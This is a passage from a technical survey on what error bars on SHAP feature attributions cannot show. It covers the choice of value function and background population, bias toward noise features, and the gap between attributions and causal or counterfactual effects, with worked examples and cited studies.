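| Whitehouse and colleagues | Population mean absolute or squared SHAP | No | Rows and outcomes | Asymptotic, if the estimates are accurate enough |
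| Miftachov and colleagues | Population SHAP value at one point, conditional value function | No | Outcome noise around a smoothed regression | Asymptotic |
| Williamson and Feng | Population share of predictive accuracy | No | Rows, outcomes and sampled coalitions | Asymptotic |
| Marx and colleagues, frequentist | Best model's explanation | No | Training rows and outcomes | At least 95% at any sample size, if the class contains the truth |
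| Marx and colleagues, Bayesian | Best model's explanation | No | Uncertainty about the model, given the data | 95%, if the prior is right |
| Marx and colleagues, conformal | Best model's explanation | No | True models and outcomes drawn from the prior | 95% on average over the prior |
| Kim and colleagues | Coefficients of a linear summary | Yes | Rows explained | Nominal, with no adjustment for selection |
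| Neuhof and Benjamini | Ranks in the trained model | Yes | Rows explained | All ranks at once, with the chosen probability |
| Goldwasser and Hooker | Top *K* in the trained model | Yes | Sampling in the explanation method | Correct top *K*, with the chosen probability |

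## What can an error bar on a SHAP value not show?

Collecting more data narrows a confidence interval around the quantity the analyst chose to estimate. That quantity depends on the value function and on the population behind the background data, and the usual intervals don't account for uncertainty about either choice. An interval can therefore be narrow and valid even when the reader needs a different quantity.

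### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are equal in 90% of rows. In the row (1,1), the output is 1 and the baseline is 0.5, so the two SHAP values must sum to 0.5.

With the interventional value function, learning $x_2$ never changes the output, so $x_2$ gets 0 and $x_1$ gets the full 0.5. The conditional value function, which uses only rows that match the known values, gives a different answer. When $x_2=1$, 90% of rows also have $x_1=1$, so learning $x_2$ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. Once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ adds nothing:

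$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(0.9-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.2$$

That leaves 0.3 for $x_1$. With 10,000 rows, a 95% interval for the conditional value of $x_2$ would run from about 0.195 to 0.205. A million rows would make the interval ten times narrower, but it would still be far from the interventional value of zero.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe the extreme case in which the two features always agree. With the conditional value function, the feature that the model doesn't use then gets 0.25 or −0.25. They argue that the interventional answer is right because a model's inputs cause its output, and setting one input by hand leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional value function and used the interventional one as an approximation, which in the view of Janzing and his colleagues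 was better than the definition.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. Conditional values can help an auditor who suspects that a model discriminates through a proxy, because they can credit a protected characteristic that the model never uses directly. But they also depend on which features the analyst lists. In the small tree from earlier sections, with independent features, each feature gets 3.75 at (1,1). If the analyst adds a third column that copies $x_2$, the conditional values become 4.17 for $x_1$ and 1.67 for each copy. The two copies together get 3.33, less than $x_2$ got alone, although the predictions haven't changed.

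Interventional values avoid this problem but require the model to make predictions for impossible rows. If one column is the product of two others, mixing rows will nearly always break that relationship. The model has learned little about such rows, yet its predictions for them affect the SHAP values. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this weakness in KernelSHAP. It uses a model that discriminates on real cases but behaves differently on the artificial ones, so its explanations look fair, and an error bar wouldn't reveal the discrimination.

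Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't resolve the dispute. Its inventors meant it to estimate conditional expectations, but as Kumar and colleagues point out, the trees have no information about the distribution of a feature they never test. Such a feature gets a SHAP value of zero, even if it is an excellent proxy.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". As with the identical columns earlier, the interventional version suits someone debugging a model, and the conditional version suits someone asking what information a feature carries. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper reporting Shapley attributions name the version it computes. Intervals need the same label. For example, the intervals from Whitehouse and colleagues apply to interventional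 values and have no guaranteed coverage for conditional ones.

### Which population supplies the background?

Even with an agreed value function, a SHAP value depends on how common each feature value is in the population. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, give a small example with three yes-or-no features, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The classifier accepts a case if at most one of them equals 1. They explain a case in which all three are 0, assuming that the features are independent and that $x$ and $y$ each equal 1 half the time:

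| How often $z=1$ | SHAP value of $z$ | SHAP values of $x$ and $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 each |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.15 each |

The feature $z$ moves from first place to last, although neither the classifier nor the case has changed. Learning that $z$ is 0 raises the expected output a lot if $z$ usually equals 1, but only a little if it is usually 0.

Cifuentes and colleagues let the analyst give a range for each feature's frequency, then find the lowest and highest possible SHAP values within those ranges. With independent yes-or-no features, the SHAP value is linear in each frequency separately, so its lowest and highest values occur when every frequency is at one end of its range. Eight features have 256 such combinations, which a computer can check quickly, but 30 features have more than a billion.

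There is probably no fast method that always works for checking how a SHAP value varies across the region. Even for a single decision tree, deciding whether the value can reach a given threshold under some distribution in the region is NP-complete, although computing it for any one distribution is fast. So is deciding whether the value can be positive under one distribution and negative under another. Deciding whether one feature outranks another throughout the region is coNP-complete, the equivalent difficulty for questions where a single counterexample proves the answer is no.

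Cifuentes and colleagues tried the method on a decision tree for California house prices, after converting all eight features to yes-or-no form. They estimated each feature's frequency from five samples of the data and let it vary by one standard deviation either way. For one house, with samples of 0.4% of the data, ocean proximity ranked above local income in 252 of the 256 frequency combinations and below it in the other four. With samples of 6.4%, ocean proximity always came first. But even with samples of 12.8%, the full ranking depended on the distribution for 10 of 20 houses. The top-three ranking depended on it for four houses with samples of 6.4%.

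These results assume independent features, which is unrealistic for house prices, as Cifuentes and colleagues acknowledge. The ranges are useful when sampling error is the only source of doubt, because more data will then shrink them. But a lender can't use more data to decide whether to compare an applicant with all applicants or only with approved ones.

The choice of population can even change a SHAP value's sign. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers a model that outputs $x_1-x_2^2$ and a person with $x_1=16$ and $x_2=4$. If $x_2$ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, its square averages 13 and the SHAP value of $x_2$ is $13-16=-3$. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, its square averages 28 and the SHAP value is $28-16=+12$. Both values are exact, yet a small increase in $x_2$ would lower this person's score at the same rate in either population.

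### Noise features with many categories

Training can introduce an error that every refit shares. A tree algorithm compares many possible splits and keeps the one that fits best, so a feature with more possible splits has more chances to fit noise. A feature with two categories has one possible split, while a feature with 20 ordered categories has 19. If each of those 19 had an independent 5% chance of looking useful by luck, at least one would do so 62% of the time. Splits on the same feature overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

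Loecher studied this bias in random forests by simulating data with five features, and Zhu and colleagues used the same design. One feature is continuous and the others have 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Only the two-category feature affects the outcome. The probability of a "yes" is $0.5-\rho$ in one of its categories and $0.5+\rho$ in the other, so $\rho$ sets the strength of the signal. Ordinary SHAP still assigns importance to the other four features, and tends to assign more to those with many distinct values.

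Loecher's *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) shows the same problem in a forest trained on data about the Titanic's passengers. The passenger ID, which should have no predictive power for new cases, gets a SHAP importance above zero. This is correct for the fixed-model target, because the trees do split on passenger ID, but it is wrong as a claim about who survived. Refitting the forest wouldn't reveal the mistake because, as the previous section explained, a bootstrap interval for an irrelevant feature can lie entirely above zero.

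The remedy uses each tree's out-of-bag rows, which its bootstrap sample left out. Loecher multiplies each SHAP value on these rows by the row's actual outcome before averaging. The multiplication is needed because the tree still splits these rows on passenger ID, which produces non-zero SHAP values. On unseen rows, the values for passenger ID are unrelated to survival, so the positive and negative products cancel, which removed the false importance.

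*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) had already suggested out-of-bag rows as a remedy. In its simulations, SHAP's bias grew with tree depth. Deep trees have small leaves, which can fit a few chance outcomes, so shallow boosted trees should be less biased than fully grown forests.

The corrections help only modestly. In the 50-feature simulation by Zhu and colleagues mentioned earlier, most of the noise features had more categories than any of the five informative ones. The table shows how often an informative feature ranked above a noise feature:

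| Importance measure | Informative feature ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 82% |
| SHAP on out-of-bag rows | 85% |
| Shrunken SHAP | 79% |

Shrunken SHAP, another of Loecher's proposals, reduces the values from training rows if they disagree with those from unseen rows. Here it did worse than no correction, although with only five runs that could be luck. Even the best method ranked a noise feature above an informative feature in about 15% of comparisons.

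### Would raising the feature raise the output?

Increasing a feature can lower the prediction even when its SHAP value is positive, though many readers take a positive value to mean the prediction would rise. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that has one input, $x$, and outputs $2-(x-1)^2$. If $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 0. A person with $x=1$ gets an output of 2, so the SHAP value of $x$ is +2. This is the model's highest possible output, so any change in $x$ would lower it.

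The size of a SHAP value can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero. When the first is 10 and the second is 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a SHAP value of 0.5. Adding 0.1 to the first feature would raise the output to 1.01, while adding 0.1 to the second would raise it to 2.

Tree models have the same problem. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and two trees give these outputs:

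| Feature value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Tree B | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both trees have an average output of 3, so at a feature value of 1 both give a SHAP value of 1. Raising the feature to 2 doubles tree A's output and reduces tree B's to zero. The SHAP value at 1 does not show which tree produced it.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version for every attribution method that satisfies efficiency, which they call completeness, and a form of linearity. For any attribution value, and any way the output could respond to the feature near the row being explained, a rich enough class of models contains a model with both. They construct this model by keeping its behavior near the row fixed and adjusting it further away until the average produces the chosen attribution.

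So no rule based only on the SHAP value can reliably tell a rising model from a falling one. Sensitivity here is the share of falling models that a rule identifies correctly, and specificity is the same share for rising models. In the worst case, the two add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip. The impossibility theorem by Caraker and colleagues relies on two models that disagree about a ranking, but this limit applies even to an analyst with a single model and exact SHAP values.

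The theorem is narrower than its title suggests, because it concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, and that case may not arise in the models that training actually produces. It also assumes that the class contains continuous piecewise-linear functions, which neural networks can represent. Trees produce steps, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly, although trees A and B show the same ambiguity. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where a SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, so anyone who knows that distance can recover the coefficient. A post on a statistics blog, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), complains that the guarantees hold mainly for models simple enough to understand without an explanation.

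Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used SHAP values to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based only on the model's behaviour near the row being explained, such as its gradient there, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. The SHAP values were estimated by sampling, so noise may have contributed to the poor results, and none of the models were trees.

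*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) provides some direct evidence for boosted trees. It tests whether changing a highlighted feature on its own could lead to approval by an XGBoost credit model. Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of the SHAP explanations, but changing it could lead to approval in only 20.6% of those. The share of available credit in use appeared in 32.3%, and changing it could lead to approval in 10.7% of those. This test is stricter than asking which way a small change would move the prediction, since the change must also be feasible and large enough to reverse the decision.

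A defender of SHAP can fairly reply that the formula is meant to divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline, not to predict the effect of a change. Someone who wants to know that effect can change the input and rerun the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This is easy for one feature of a tree ensemble. The output can change only at the thresholds in the trees, so one run between each pair of neighbouring thresholds gives the complete answer for that row.

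### Can an irrelevant feature rank first?

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) object to SHAP on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Their example is a decision tree with four binary features. It outputs 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise.

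When all four features are 0, the output is 0. Fixing the last three features at 0 guarantees that output whatever the first one is, so the first feature is irrelevant to this prediction. Yet with all combinations equally likely, its SHAP value is 0.172, which is larger in absolute terms than the −0.120 each relevant feature gets.

The calculation is correct. The tree can output 1 only if the first feature is 0, so learning that it is 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. SHAP averages over cases where the other features are still unknown, but relevance depends on what is true once they are fixed. A reader would still be wrong to take the top-ranked feature as the reason for the output.

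Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one row in 61.7% of the functions, and ranked first for at least one row in 1.9%. These percentages make the problem look more common than it is among individual predictions, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 rows is affected. An irrelevant feature ranked first in only 1,664 of about 1.05 million rows, or 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for functions with any number of yes-or-no features, but not that this is common in trained models.

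There seems to be no detailed published rebuttal, but the critics have considered some objections. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) discusses whether defining an explanation differently would answer its criticism of SHAP, and finds that its conclusion still holds when only the smallest sufficient sets are counted. It also acknowledges that its examples could be criticized as small and artificial.

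The critics have since softened their position. In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game* (2025), from the same line of research, attributes the flaws solely to the value function and keeps the Shapley formula. Its replacement value function gives credit to a feature when adding it to a set of fixed features makes the set sufficient for the prediction. In the four-feature example, a set is sufficient only if it contains the last three features, so these get one third each and the first gets zero. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes a simple change to the SHAP software along these lines, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires a feature's score to be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

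The corrected scores measure something different and narrower than ordinary SHAP values do. If a hospital classifies patients as high-risk above 50%, a feature could raise a patient's risk from 60% to 95% and still get a corrected score of zero, because it never changes the classification. A doctor might still want to know about that feature.

### Why a stable attribution is not a causal effect

When Janzing and colleagues call SHAP a causal problem, they mean the effect of a model's inputs on its output, and they explicitly set aside causes in the outside world. Typing a different blood pressure into a model changes its prediction, but that change doesn't show what would happen to a patient whose blood pressure changed.

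For example, suppose a drug lowers every patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points. Half the patients are severely ill, with a 40% risk if untreated, and the other half have a 10% risk. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among treated patients, the death rate is

$$0.8\times35\%+0.2\times5\%=29\%$$

and among untreated patients it is 16%. A model that knows only who took the drug will learn these two rates. The average risk is 22.5%, so for a treated patient the drug gets a SHAP value of +6.5 points, even though it reduced that patient's risk by 5.

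With enough patients, every retrained model would give a SHAP value of almost exactly +6.5, and the error bar would shrink toward zero. That value is correct for the population target. The problem is that the model doesn't include severity.

If the analyst adds severity to the model, the drug's interventional SHAP value for a treated patient becomes −2.5 points. This has the right sign but is only half the drug's effect, because SHAP compares the patient with a background in which half the patients already take the drug. In this example the analyst can double the value to get the full effect of −5, but knowing that severity was the only missing variable requires medical knowledge or a randomised trial.

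*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) builds some of that knowledge into the value function. The analyst supplies assumptions about which features affect which others, and a feature can then get credit for its indirect effects on the prediction. If exercise lowers blood pressure and the model uses only blood pressure, exercise gets some of the credit. But the credit still concerns the model's prediction, and it depends on the assumed direction of cause and effect. An analyst who wrongly assumed that blood pressure determines how much people exercise would get a different value for exercise, and retraining the model would not reveal the mistake.
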